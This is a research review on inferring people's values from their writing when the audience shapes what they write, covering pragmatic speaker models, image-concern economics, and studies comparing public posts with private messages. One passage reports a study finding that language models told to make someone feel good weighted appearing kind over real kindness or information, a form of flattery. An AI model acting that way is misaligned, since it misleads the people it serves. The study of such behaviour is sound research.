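Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann, a fictional speaker, would say in 12 scenarios. The scenarios combined each of four ratings with each of three goals for Ann, who wanted to be informative, kind, or both. People built her answer by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about a bad poem, people turned to phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". Such a phrase isn't very informative or very flattering, but it suggests that the speaker cares about being informative and kind.

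The researchers then compared the full model with versions missing one or two of the goals. The last column is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which compares how probable each model makes the data and penalizes models flexible enough to fit anything. More negative values indicate a worse model.

| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
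| Informative, kind, appearing well | 0.97 | – |
| Informative, appearing well | 0.96 | −11.14 |
| Informative, kind | 0.92 | −25.06 |
| Informative only | 0.83 | −274.89 |
| Kind, appearing well | 0.23 | −864 |
| Appearing well only | 0.23 | −873.83 |
| Kind only | 0.22 | −885.52 |

The top two models were nearly tied on variance explained, but the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the runner-up. It was also the only model to reproduce the strong preference for calling the worst poems "not terrible" or "not bad".

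The goal of appearing well had the largest weight under all three instructions, though none of them mentioned it: 0.62 when Ann was to be informative, 0.44 when she was to be kind, and 0.54 when she was to be both. The model also predicts that someone who wants to seem honest will be harsher than someone who simply is honest, so an analyst shouldn't assume that blunt writing is unaffected by how the writer wants to appear.

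Yoon and colleagues had developed the model on similar earlier experiments, but they registered this test in advance, so it is good evidence about this task. The task is narrow, though, because people predicted what a fictional character would say by choosing from eight phrases.

### From Ann's opinion to a writer's values

To infer values, an analyst would replace the poem's rating with the writer's value, but the model would still have two gaps. Yoon and colleagues estimated Ann's weights separately for each instruction and didn't try to model how a situation sets them. An audience correction needs such a model to work out how the weights change when the nurse switches from writing to her sister to writing to her employers. The model also stops at a speaker who manages her listener's impression of her, while the analyst has to reason one level further, as a reader who sees through that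 speaker. Yoon and colleagues mention such a reader in a footnote but leave him out because they think people reason this way only in very special relationships.

Another problem is that someone reading a stranger's post knows neither the writer's goals nor the true state. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that the model can recover a speaker's goals from her words and the true state, or the true state from her words and her goals. The goals may also be values themselves, like "face" in Schwartz's list. Ann's wish to spare Bob's feelings, for example, looks a lot like benevolence.

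The inference becomes easier when the reader knows what the speaker stands to gain. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes a speaker who maximizes λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (her own reward), where λ is her benevolence. In the first of two experiments, 626 people judged advice from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. In one scenario, the adviser recommended a credit card and earned a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller when they thought the adviser was benevolent. The average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at .94 to .99 in three kinds of scenario.

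So people can discount for motive roughly as the theory prescribes, at least when they are told the incentive and the relationship. However, they were judging credit cards, houses and medicines, not the adviser's values. When adviser and listener shared the pay-off, a larger incentive raised trust, so a statement should not always be discounted because its audience rewards it.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who expects a persuader to offer her best argument, and who therefore treats a weak argument for a claim as evidence against it. At the green workplace, a lukewarm remark about recycling might lower the estimate for the same reason that silence does.

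### Three ways to take the audience into account

Inverting a writer model is the most demanding option. The simplest is to add the audience as a predictor, by training one model to estimate a value from the text and a label such as "friends" or "work". This requires texts labelled by audience, from writers whose values have been measured. A model that only adds a fixed adjustment for the workplace will still be wrong, because the audience changes how strongly a remark indicates the value. In the green example, the odds that a writer cares are 13.5 times as high if they make the remark as if they stay silent among friends, but only 6 times as high at work. The model therefore has to let the weight of each word vary with the audience, which takes more data.

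Another option is to fit a separate model for each audience. Each model learns that audience's vocabulary and norms, but it needs its own sample of writers with known values, and a model for friends doesn't help with an audience that nobody has sampled. *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey by Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), reports a related problem with differences between writers. Programs that label parts of speech did better on texts by older people, because the standard training texts favour them. The survey also cites tools for judging sentiment and detecting bullying that improved once they took account of social groups. These results are encouraging for the simpler methods, although the studies looked at differences between writers rather than between audiences.

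To use inversion, an analyst needs to know how often people with each value would write a given thing for a given audience. He can estimate those rates from the same kind of labelled sample, with the practical advantage that the prior stays separate. If the share of people who care is different in a new town, he only has to change that number, whereas a model trained directly on labels has the old share built in. If a theory like Yoon and colleagues' is right, he could also work out the rates for a new audience from what those readers reward. But then he has to know what the writer believed about her readers, what else she could have written, and how much weight she gave each goal. The model of this family in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) needed fifteen parameters just to explain how people understand modifiers.

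For most purposes today, it seems sensible to start by adding the audience as a predictor and letting it change the weight of the words. Inversion is worth the extra work when the audience is new or the prior is likely to change.

### When the writer model is wrong

Suppose the analyst believes that the office has a strong green norm, but colleagues there actually talk as freely as friends do. He will estimate a 0.60 chance that someone who made the remark cares, when the correct figure is 0.86, and the error will come entirely from his correction. Using one rate for a whole office is also only an approximation, because people differ in how much they care about the impression they make, and some may not choose their words strategically at all. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite wording as a mixture of what benefits the individual and what the community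 usually does. A person who copies her colleagues out of habit will not respond to a new audience as a strategic writer would.

Research on robots that learn goals by watching people has studied this kind of error most closely. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 people who crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people just played. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn a bonus if it did well, so they had a reason to make the safe colours obvious. A program inferred which colours were safe, with one version assuming that people were just playing and another that they were teaching.

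Assuming that people were teaching when they were only playing did more harm than assuming they were only playing when they were teaching. More surprisingly, the model that took people literally did at least as well as the teaching model even with people who were trying to teach. The teaching model was well regarded and had been fitted to human data, but it was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach.

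A model that fits behaviour better also isn't guaranteed to infer goals better. Milli and Dragan give a small example with two possible goals and three possible behaviours. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, yet it gives the true goals a probability of only 0.125, against 0.148 for the other. It predicts better overall but is less accurate on the one ambiguous behaviour, where the goal is hard to infer. Similarly, a writer model that predicts wording very well could be worse at inferring the writer's values than one that predicts it less well.

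Other results support correcting texts, even though this one seems to count against it. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that biased people were nearly rational did far more harm than the biases themselves did when the program knew about them. That program could use exactly the right model of each bias, whereas Milli and Dragan had only the best one available. Their theorem is also limited to people who want the observer to learn the truth, so it may not apply to a writer keen to impress her boss.

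Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in contrived cases, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goals is at most proportional to the error in the model. Nobody has shown that those assumptions hold for people writing posts. Until someone does, an audience correction should be tested on people whose values are known by other means, and trusted only if it is more accurate than the uncorrected estimate, however well the writer model fits their wording.

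### Joining writer models to language models

Ann had eight phrases to choose from, but someone writing a post has no fixed list. The framework explains a choice by what the speaker could have said instead, so it needs a source of alternatives, such as a language model. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents systems in which a language model proposes and judges alternatives, and explicit rules then do the reasoning. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. They were worse at judging them when the theory required a formal measure instead of an intuitive impression, which is a drawback for a method that depends on probabilities.

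A language model could also stand in for the writer. An analyst might ask it how likely an environmentalist would be to send a certain message to colleagues, ask the same about an indifferent person, and put the two answers into Bayes' rule. Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* gives this idea some support, finding that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from research on human politeness. But matching the direction of an effect is easier than getting the rates right, and the estimate depends heavily on the rates, as the green example shows.

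Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closest to inferring a speaker's priorities this way, though their speakers are language models. They gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the scenarios that Yoon and colleagues had used, recorded which phrases the models chose, and inferred from those choices how much weight each model put on informing, being kind and making a good impression. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than in people. Models told to make someone feel good put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on actual kindness or information, as the researchers had predicted for flattery.

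That inversion recovered something like values from words because Murthy and colleagues knew the true rating in every scenario and could ask the same question many times, neither of which is possible with someone's old emails. When they tried open-ended text, smaller models failed to produce alternatives that covered the full range of opinions, and the researchers also had trouble using the probabilities the models assigned to the phrases.

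Language models make some allowance for a speaker's motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answers less after deliberate advice from another player than after secretly seeing that player's answer. An analyst must draw the same distinction between a sales pitch and a diary. In short scenarios about advisers and bonuses, models without extended reasoning tracked the rational model well, with correlations above 0.78. On 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube, the correlation fell below 0.2, though prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved it substantially. These models are now old, but the drop suggests that telling a language model who the audience was may not be an adequate substitute for explicitly modelling the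 writer.

That shortcut is still worth testing. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) reports that adding rational speech act reasoning clearly improved how language models produced language, but that even without it, the best models already understood language about as accurately as people. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes a check that compares a model's behaviour as a listener with what Bayes' rule implies from the same model's behaviour as a speaker. If the model would never say a sentence in some situation, it should rule that situation out on hearing the sentence. A model that fails this check has no consistent picture of the writer that could be inverted to infer the writer's values.

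*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) models a listener who considers whether a speaker is honest or deceptive, instead of assuming that speakers are cooperative. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences in a game together with the quirks in how they choose, and predicts their later choices better than when it fixes their preferences in advance. None of these systems infers a person's lasting values from ordinary writing for a known audience. Data on what people with known values write to different readers is also missing, and without it nobody can check the rates that a language model supplies.

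## Why writing for an audience can hide values rather than shift them

An analyst who knew exactly how people with each value write for each audience might still be unable to correct for the audience's effect. Sometimes an audience shifts what everyone writes by the same amount, and an analyst who knows that amount can subtract it. But an audience can also lead people with different values to write the same things, and then no correction can distinguish them by their writing. Bayes' rule still gives the best available estimate, but that estimate may be little better than a guess.

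Economists have worked out the difference between hiding values and shifting them most carefully, though mainly for donations and other good deeds. Their models depend on image concern, which is how much a given person cares about the impression an act makes.

### When everyone cares equally about appearances

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, model a person who can give up money to do good. Her payoff is

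(v · e − c) · a + μ · v̂

Here a is 1 if she does the good deed and 0 if she doesn't, c is what she gives up to do it, e is the good it does, and v is how much she cares about doing good. The last term is her reputation, where v̂ is what observers conclude about v, and μ is how much she cares about her image, which grows with visibility.

In a simple case, everyone has the same known μ, say 0.4, and the values people place on the deed are spread evenly from €0 to €100. At any given price, those who pay value the deed at €50 more on average than those who refuse. Being taken for a giver is therefore worth 0.4 × €50, or €20, to everyone. Someone who values the deed at €30 will pay up to €50 for it, and someone who values it at €60 will pay up to €80. The ranking stays the same, and an analyst can recover both values by subtracting €20.

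The subtraction stops working at the end of the scale. If no price goes above €100, everyone who values the deed at €80 or more will accept every price, and their answers will be identical.

A yes-or-no choice can lose even more information. Suppose half the people value the deed at €80 and half at €20, and it costs €40. Without image concern, only those who value it at €80 pay, so the choice reveals a person's value. Once μ passes one third, some of those who value it at €20 start paying to look good. Above two thirds everyone pays, and the choice reveals nothing, even if the analyst knows μ exactly. For the same reason, a statement of support that every employee posts on the same day reveals nothing about what any one of them values.

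### Saving a life in front of a committee

Bénabou and colleagues tested their model on 697 people at the University of Bonn. Each chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a tuberculosis charity in India, enough to treat five patients and save one life on average. Some participants faced a single offer of €100. Others filled in a list of 21 choices, with offers from €0 to €200, knowing that the computer would pick one at random to count. (The experimenters carried out the choices of one pair of participants per session.)

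In the low-visibility condition, not even the experimenters could link a choice to a name. In the high-visibility condition, participants knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate it. The table shows how many chose the donation over €100.

| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Price list | 48.3% | 71.9% |

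The committee added 23.6 percentage points on the price list but only 3.7 on the single offer, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. The model predicts this kind of reversal. To look generous on the list, someone has to turn down high offers as well as low ones, which isn't worth it if he cares only a little about his image. If he cares a lot, the list lets him make a large gesture at a low average cost. The computer picks the offer at random, so turning down every offer up to €200 costs him only €100 on average.

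The difference between the two increases is significant at the 1% level. The evidence is weaker that the list produced fewer donations at low visibility (p = 0.065) and more at high visibility (p = 0.070), and Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. When they offered 366 other people a university shop voucher instead of a donation, the two methods gave similar results, which suggests that concern for image caused the differences in donations.

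So the amount to subtract for a given audience may also depend on how people express themselves. A writer who declares that she would never work for an oil company, when no oil company has offered her a job, is in much the same position as someone filling in the list. A correction based on public commitments that require sacrifice could be far too small for declarations like hers.

Each person took part in only one condition, so the experiment can't show whether the committee changed anyone's rank. But the share of people who turned down even €200, the end of the scale, rose from 26.4% to 43.8% under observation, and the list can't distinguish between these people.

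### When some people care more than others

People also differ in how much they care about their image, and an analyst usually doesn't know who cares most. A simple model shows the effect:

score = value + visibility × image concern

Let values have a variance of 1 across people, and let image concern have a variance of 0.5 and be independent of values. The variance of the scores is then 1 + 0.5 × visibility². (These numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve.)

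| Visibility | Variance of scores | Share due to values | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 70% |

Suppose a woman's value is one point above average and her image concern is average, while a man's value is average and his image concern is one point above average. In private, she scores one point higher than he does. At a visibility of 1 they score the same, and at 2 he scores higher.

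Subtracting the average effect of the audience corrects the group's mean but leaves the last two columns unchanged. The analyst should also pull each score towards the mean. At a visibility of 2, the best estimate for someone who scores three points above average is a value one point above average. This makes the estimates less extreme but keeps people in the same order, including any who were ranked wrongly. Only information about each person's own image concern would help correct the order.

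*Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) reaches a similar result in a model where observers know that people show off. Observers give less credit for a good deed when it is highly visible, so people have less reason to exaggerate. If ξ is the share due to values and x is visibility, then with the numbers above the paper's equation becomes ξ = 1 / (1 + 0.5x²ξ²). The share falls to 0.77 at a visibility of 1 and 0.59 at 2, so the audience's scepticism limits this fall but does not prevent it.

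Ali and Bénabou credit this result about individuals to earlier papers, and their own main result is about whole societies. In a large group, individual differences in image concern cancel out, but the average level of concern can change without anyone measuring it, and visibility magnifies the effect of that change. If posts supporting gay marriage become more common over ten years, the cause may be a change in values or in the pressure to post. To subtract the average effect, an analyst has to know what it was in each year.

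An audience can also make people look less alike. In Ali and Bénabou's model, greater visibility raises everyone's contributions but also spreads them out, because some people respond to it more than others. A wide range of scores in public posts is therefore not a reliable sign that people are showing their real differences.

The scores do reflect who cares about appearances. At a visibility of 2, image concern accounts for two thirds of their variance. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study the general problem, in which people differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can do more to impress. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their skill at impressing others and less about their natural behaviour. They also show that extra observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. For example, if a manager joins a group chat among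 colleagues, the colleagues may learn less about one another than before.

### How much image concern varies

The size of the loss depends on how much people differ in image concern. Henry and Sonntag (2019) tried to measure this directly in *Measuring image concern*. In their game, a player received 100 tokens, worth €10, and could put some into a lottery for a stranger. Each token given raised the stranger's chance of winning a prize by one percentage point. If the stranger won nothing, an observer would see the player's photograph, unless the player had paid to keep it hidden. The observer never learned how much the player had given, so generous players had as much to hide as mean ones. The most a player would pay for anonymity therefore measured image concern independently of generosity.

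Of the 104 people who played this role, 40% offered nothing and more than 22% offered over 20 tokens. Each person's offers changed little over four rounds with different observers, which suggests a fairly stable trait, at least within one session. People who said it was important to them not to seem selfish also offered more. Age, occupation and similar facts predicted offers poorly, so an analyst probably couldn't infer a writer's image concern from a profile page, although a sample this small could miss some links.

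The observer's one effect was that participants who weren't French offered less to stay anonymous when the observer wasn't French either. Treating visibility as a single number for everyone is therefore a simplification.

Another finding is a bigger problem for the variance example. The participants later played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. When nobody was watching, those with more image concern cooperated less. Henry and Sonntag take this as evidence that these participants were more selfish. If so, image concern isn't independent of values, and the people who respond most to an audience are also those who behave most selfishly without one.

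A negative correlation between value and image concern makes the loss much worse. With a correlation of −0.5 in the example, the share of the variation in values that the scores can predict falls to 0.53 at a visibility of 1 and to 0.05 at 2. With a strong enough negative correlation, the people who look most generous in public would be the least generous in private. A positive correlation would make public scores more useful. Henry and Sonntag's result is a reason to doubt that value and image concern are independent, but it comes from one small laboratory sample playing for a few euros, which is too little evidence to supply a figure for a correction.

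### Weighting texts by their visibility

Errors caused by mood or subject matter average out across many texts by one person, but errors caused by image concern don't, because the person brings the same concern to every public post.

Suppose the score for each text in the example also varies randomly, with a variance of 1. The score from one private message then has a variance of 2, half of it due to values. The average score from a hundred posts at a visibility of 2 has a variance of 3.01, a third of it due to values. One private message is therefore better evidence of a person's values than a hundred public posts, and a thousand posts would be hardly any better than a hundred.

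Adding the posts to the private message still raises the predictable share of the variation in values from 0.5 to 0.6. The best estimate gives the message twice the weight of the whole set of posts. But pooling all 101 texts equally, which is close to common practice, makes almost no use of the private message.

Giving public posts less weight makes sense when estimating a writer's sincere values, but those posts are the better evidence of what the writer will defend in public.

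Public posts deserve even less weight if writers respond to the weighting. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives an example in which an analyst starts by taking the data at face value, with a weight of 1. People then exaggerate, so the analyst lowers the weight, and they exaggerate less. The process settles at 0.68, where the weight fits the data that people produce in response to it. Yet the estimates are most accurate at 0.59, because the lower weight gives people less reason to exaggerate. This further reduction matters only for writers who know that someone is scoring them, so the ordinary weight is right for old posts.

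### From donations to words

These models describe acts that require some sacrifice, and most writing requires very little. A donation is informative partly because it is a greater sacrifice for someone who doesn't care about the cause. Almost anyone can type a kind sentence, so public writing might hide values even more than public giving does. But insincere writing still has drawbacks, since many people dislike lying and friends may notice the pretense.

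In the models, nearly everyone also wants to look good in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for gifts to a tuberculosis charity but not for posts about immigration, where the same view can win approval from one audience and disapproval from another. Concern for image would then raise a person's score when they write for one group and lower it when they write for another, and an analyst who treated all public posts alike would miss this.

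*Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (2026) models campaign rhetoric as a signal of what politicians want. In this model, politicians with unpopular preferences try to sound like those with popular ones, who try to set themselves apart, and the imitation makes it harder for voters to choose well. Politicians may also talk more about cultural issues than about the economy when their position on culture comes across more clearly, even if voters care more about the economy. How often a subject comes up may therefore be a poor guide to its importance. But people writing casual posts are probably less calculating than politicians campaigning for office.

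Text may also have an advantage over donations. The variance example reduces everything to one score, while a long text has many features, and writers probably control some of them better than others. A man who praises teamwork in every post may still describe his colleagues only as obstacles. Frankel and Kartik mention work by the economist Ian Ball on how to weight several features when people can manipulate each to a different degree. If some features respond to image concern and others mostly to values, an analyst could use the first kind to estimate how much a writer is performing, and so recover some of the information about values that a single score loses. Researchers would need to compare how the same people write for different audiences to find out which features are which.

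## Private and public writing by the same people

If some people let researchers read both their public posts and their private messages, an analyst can see how far the two differ. She first scores both kinds of text for everyone in a calibration sample, a smaller group for whom a second, more trusted measure exists. She then learns how the gap between the two scores depends on the audience, such as the number of readers or whether an employer is among them. Finally, she uses the expected gap to correct the scores of people who have left only public text. She compares public and private text by the same person because people who post on a professional network may have different values from people who don't. Comparing two separate groups would mix that difference with the effect of the audience.

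Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the sample average 4.5 for benevolence in public posts and 4.0 in private messages. The simplest correction subtracts the gap of 0.5 from everyone, so a stranger with a public score of 5.5 gets 5.0. An analyst with paired texts can do better by fitting a line:

predicted private score = 4.0 + b × (public score − 4.5)

If b is 0.5, the estimate for the stranger is 4.5. The slope b is low when people who look unusually kind in public are often not unusually kind in private. In the earlier example, where image concern made up two thirds of the variation in public scores, b would be one third. Calculating that required knowing how much people differ in image concern. With paired texts, the analyst can estimate b without measuring anyone's image concern.

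The pairs also show how much the correction leaves unexplained. Public scores predict private scores less accurately when the correlation between them is lower. In the same example, the correlation would be 0.58.

A low correlation can also come from poor measurement. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018) reports that stress scores for the same people's Facebook and Twitter posts correlated at only 0.28. The scores came from a word list developed on Twitter, and the list may have worked badly on Facebook. If half the variation in each score were noise, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of 0.56. An analyst can check for such noise by randomly splitting each person's public posts in half and measuring how well the scores from the two halves agree.

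That project also partly carried out the third step, by adapting a model trained on Facebook to the language of Twitter. But it aimed to estimate stress in whole counties, and it corrected for differences between two platforms rather than between public and private writing. Nobody appears to have carried out all three steps for values.

### Leaders on tape

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces found thousands of recordings that Saddam Hussein had made of his meetings and telephone calls. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and he didn't expect outsiders to hear it. Two political scientists compared 58,000 words of this private speech with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

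The researchers used software that scores a leader's beliefs from his choice of words. For example, it checks whether the verbs he uses for other countries' actions are hostile or friendly, and whether he prefers words like "possibility" or words like "absolutely". The table shows how many standard deviations Saddam's scores were above or below the average for 110 other world leaders.

| Score | All topics, private | All topics, public | United States, private | United States, public |
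|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that he could control events | +1.25 | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Complexity of thinking | +0.25 | −0.75 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Friendliness of others' actions | −1.21 | −1.05 | −0.79 | −2.11 |
| Friendliness of his own side's actions | −1.87 | −1.27 | −4.53 | −1.13 |

The researchers made the same comparison for Iran and Israel, which gave 16 pairs of scores in all. In 13 of them, the public and private scores were both above or both below the average leader's. They concluded that Saddam held broadly the same view of the world in both settings, and that private beliefs can be inferred from public speech. The main exception was that he spoke in more complex terms in private.

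This is a weak test for anyone who wants to correct a score. When Saddam talked about the United States, he described his own side's actions as more hostile in private than in public by 3.4 standard deviations, yet the pair counts as a match because both scores are below average. He also described the Americans as more hostile in public than in private. One would expect both differences from a leader addressing a crowd. The private material on the United States ran to only about 7,000 words, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The 16 comparisons also overlap, since the scores for all topics include the text about the three countries.

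The finding on complexity probably extends beyond dictators. Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, asked people to present themselves as either extroverted or introverted. Some did so online, where others could read it, and some in a private text document. Those who did so online used more certain and definite language. This could mislead a model that infers values from word counts, because in the Reddit data the use of words of absolute certainty correlated with lower conservation.

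Results for John F. Kennedy are less consistent. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied the same kind of verb coding to Kennedy's public statements and to newly available records of the crisis. An operational code is a leader's set of beliefs about what politics is like and how to act in it. Marfleet found evidence that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first, and tracked how his beliefs changed during the crisis. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon returned to Kennedy in 2009 and reached a conclusion closer to the one about Saddam, that public statements can reveal private beliefs. If the gap between Kennedy's public and private statements did change within a few weeks, a correction learned from a leader's calmer years could fail in a crisis, when people most want to know what the leader thinks.

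Analysts already profile leaders from public speech alone. Dyson (2017) used Vladimir Putin's speeches and interviews to study his worldview. The work on Saddam gives some reason to take such profiles seriously, but we can't use it to correct them, because it covers the gaps between only one man's public and private speech, and nobody knows whether Putin's are similar. Data on more leaders would help, but few have left private recordings, and Nixon's experience discouraged his successors from making any.

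### Facebook posts and text messages

The best study of ordinary people's public and private text is *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023). Its 120 participants were American adults who shared their Facebook status updates and installed an app that recorded the text messages they typed on their phones. The median participant supplied about 12,800 words from Facebook and 3,600 from text messages.

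The two kinds of writing differed a great deal. On Facebook, people wrote more about leisure and shared more pleasant feelings. In text messages, they made plans, said "you" more often, and agreed to things ("yes", "ok"). Liu and colleagues then took models that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts, ran them on both kinds of text, and compared the estimates with participants' survey answers about themselves. The figures for gender are the share of correct predictions, and the rest are correlations.

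| Estimate | Type of model | Facebook | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Word-based | .68 | .45 |
| Gender | Word-based | .91 | .80 |
| Depression | Word-based | .36 | .29 |
| Depression | Neural network | .25 | .08 |
| Life satisfaction | Word-based | .21 | .14 |
| Life satisfaction | Neural network | .31 | .31 |
| Stress | Word-based | .21 | .18 |
| Stress | Neural network | .21 | .23 |

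Only the differences for age and gender were statistically significant. Because the other six were not, Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained on Facebook can be used on text messages.

The sample is too small for much confidence in that. With 120 people, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.41 for a correlation of 0.25, and roughly −0.10 to 0.26 for a correlation of 0.08. If the estimates from the two kinds of text correlate at 0.5, the true difference in accuracy would have to be about 0.25 for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the Facebook correlations for mental health are no larger than that, so the study could easily have missed a complete loss of accuracy. Detecting a loss of 0.1 would take about 800 people.

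Even with a larger sample, correlations with self-reports wouldn't show how large the gap between Facebook and text messages is or how much it varies. If everyone seemed one point happier on Facebook, the correlation would stay the same, but a paired correction would have to account for that point. Two sources can also be equally accurate while disagreeing about particular people. The results are still useful for deciding whether to run a model on text messages.

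Liu and colleagues also trained new models on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Models trained on text messages did better on Facebook posts than on text messages, with correlations of .32 against .09 for depression and .38 against .12 for stress. The Facebook results may overstate how well models trained on private text work on public text, because the models may have partly recognized individuals they had trained on. Liu and colleagues left the person being tested out of the training data when they tested a model on the kind of text it had learned from, but they don't describe doing so across the two kinds.

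A correction has to work for new people, which seems to be harder. In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019), a depression model trained on Facebook correlated with survey scores at .32 among Facebook users and .12 in a separate sample of Twitter users. Both the platform and the people had changed, so it isn't clear which contributed more to the drop.

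The amount of text matters too. *Facebook versus Twitter* (Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar, 2018) compared the same users on the two platforms and found that models trained on Facebook better predicted age, gender, stress and empathy. The advantage disappeared when the models were trained on samples of equal size. An analyst who finds that private messages give worse estimates than public posts should therefore first check whether there are fewer private messages.

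### Second accounts and private messages

Some people keep two accounts on the same platform, one for everybody and one for a few chosen followers. This helps researchers because the software is the same and only the audience differs. On Instagram, users call the main account a "Rinsta" (real Instagram) and the restricted one a "Finsta" (fake Instagram). In *On Finsta, I can say 'Hail Satan'*, Taber and Whittaker (2020) had 88 people who used both fill in a standard personality questionnaire three times, once each for how they were offline, on the main account and on the restricted one. The main accounts had about 1,000 followers on average and the restricted ones about 170.

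| Trait | Main account compared with offline | Restricted account compared with offline |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | No clear difference | Lower |
| Extraversion | Higher | Higher still |
| Agreeableness | No clear difference | Lower |
| Neuroticism | Lower | No clear difference |

Openness, the fifth trait, didn't differ. The restricted account was closer to the offline self on neuroticism, as expected if people hide their worries from a large audience, but further from it on the other three traits. Participants used the restricted account to complain, show themselves breaking rules and voice opinions they would keep off the main account. If offline personality is the standard, correcting towards the restricted account would improve the estimate of neuroticism but worsen the estimates of those three traits.

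Taber and Whittaker measured how people saw themselves on each account but didn't score their posts. Participants also knew that the researchers wanted to compare the accounts, and they rated each one just after an interview about it, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Taber (2023), in *Understanding How Social Norms and Affordances Explain Self-Presentation on Social Media*, reports two findings that are more encouraging for the use of public text. People who were more extraverted offline also tended to be more extraverted on Facebook and Snapchat, so some differences between people persisted across settings. And observers' impressions of Instagram profiles were closer to the owner's offline personality than to the one the owner reported having on Instagram.

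Hogan (2025), in *K-Pop Fans’ Main and Priv Accounts*, analysed 44,097 tweets, about 605,000 words, from nine fans of Korean pop music who each had a public and a protected Twitter account. On a scale of emotional tone where 50 is neutral, the public accounts averaged 56 and the protected accounts 34. Negative emotion words made up 1.4% of the public text and 2.6% of the protected text, while positive emotion words made up about 3% of both.

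So these fans apparently left out complaints in public more than they added cheerfulness. That misleads an analyst less than claiming feelings one doesn't have, because what remains in the public text may be sincere. Eight of the nine fans had a more positive tone on their public account, so one or two people probably didn't produce the pattern. But we can't tell from nine people in one close-knit community how large the gap is elsewhere, and even among them it wasn't constant. One fan said that when her mood was very low she stopped considering her audience and tweeted freely.

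In *Managing Impressions and Relationships on Facebook*, Bazarova, Taft and colleagues (2013) studied the same contrast within Facebook, using status updates, posts on friends' pages and private messages from 79 people. Those who reported more concern about how they came across used more positive emotion words in their status updates. Liu and colleagues, citing this work, add that this link was absent from private messages. If the result holds up in a larger sample, an analyst estimating how much a writer is performing could use the gap in positive words between their public and private writing as a rough measure of image concern.

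Not all public posts are polished, though. *"Disclosure motivations" for airing private matters in online public places* (Segelken, 2014) describes a study in which Bazarova and Yoon Hyung Choi had 80 students copy their most recent status updates, wall posts and private messages into a survey. The students mostly posted status updates to win approval, but about one in five updates involved self-expression, often venting, and these were more intimate. A correction that treats every public post as equally guarded would overcorrect these updates. In a further study, 141 people rated 1,628 of their own Facebook messages and reported more intense and more negative emotions in the private ones.

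None of this research measured values. The work on Saddam and Kennedy scored political beliefs and style of thinking. Liu and colleagues estimated demographic facts and mental health and checked the estimates against self-reports, while Taber and Whittaker relied entirely on self-reports. Hogan and Bazarova mostly studied mood and tone. We can't assume that values shift as much as mood does. A man who complains about his job only to his friends may care about achievement just as much when he writes publicly. But many programs infer values partly from emotional words and swearing, so a change in mood could be mistaken for a change in values.

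### Self-presentation in private

A paired correction treats the private score as more trustworthy than the public one. Even if the private self is the right target, which is a separate question, the analyst has to assume that private writing is free of self-presentation. Otherwise, the gap between the scores measures only how the person's self-presentation differs between private and public writing.

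Subtracting the measured gap between a person's public and private writing from the public score leaves any error in the private score uncorrected. If a woman's posts overstate her benevolence by 1.0 and her messages to friends overstate it by 0.4, the gap is 0.6 and the corrected score is still 0.4 too high. If instead her friends enjoy rudeness and her messages understate her benevolence by 0.4, the gap is 1.4 and the corrected score is 0.4 too low.

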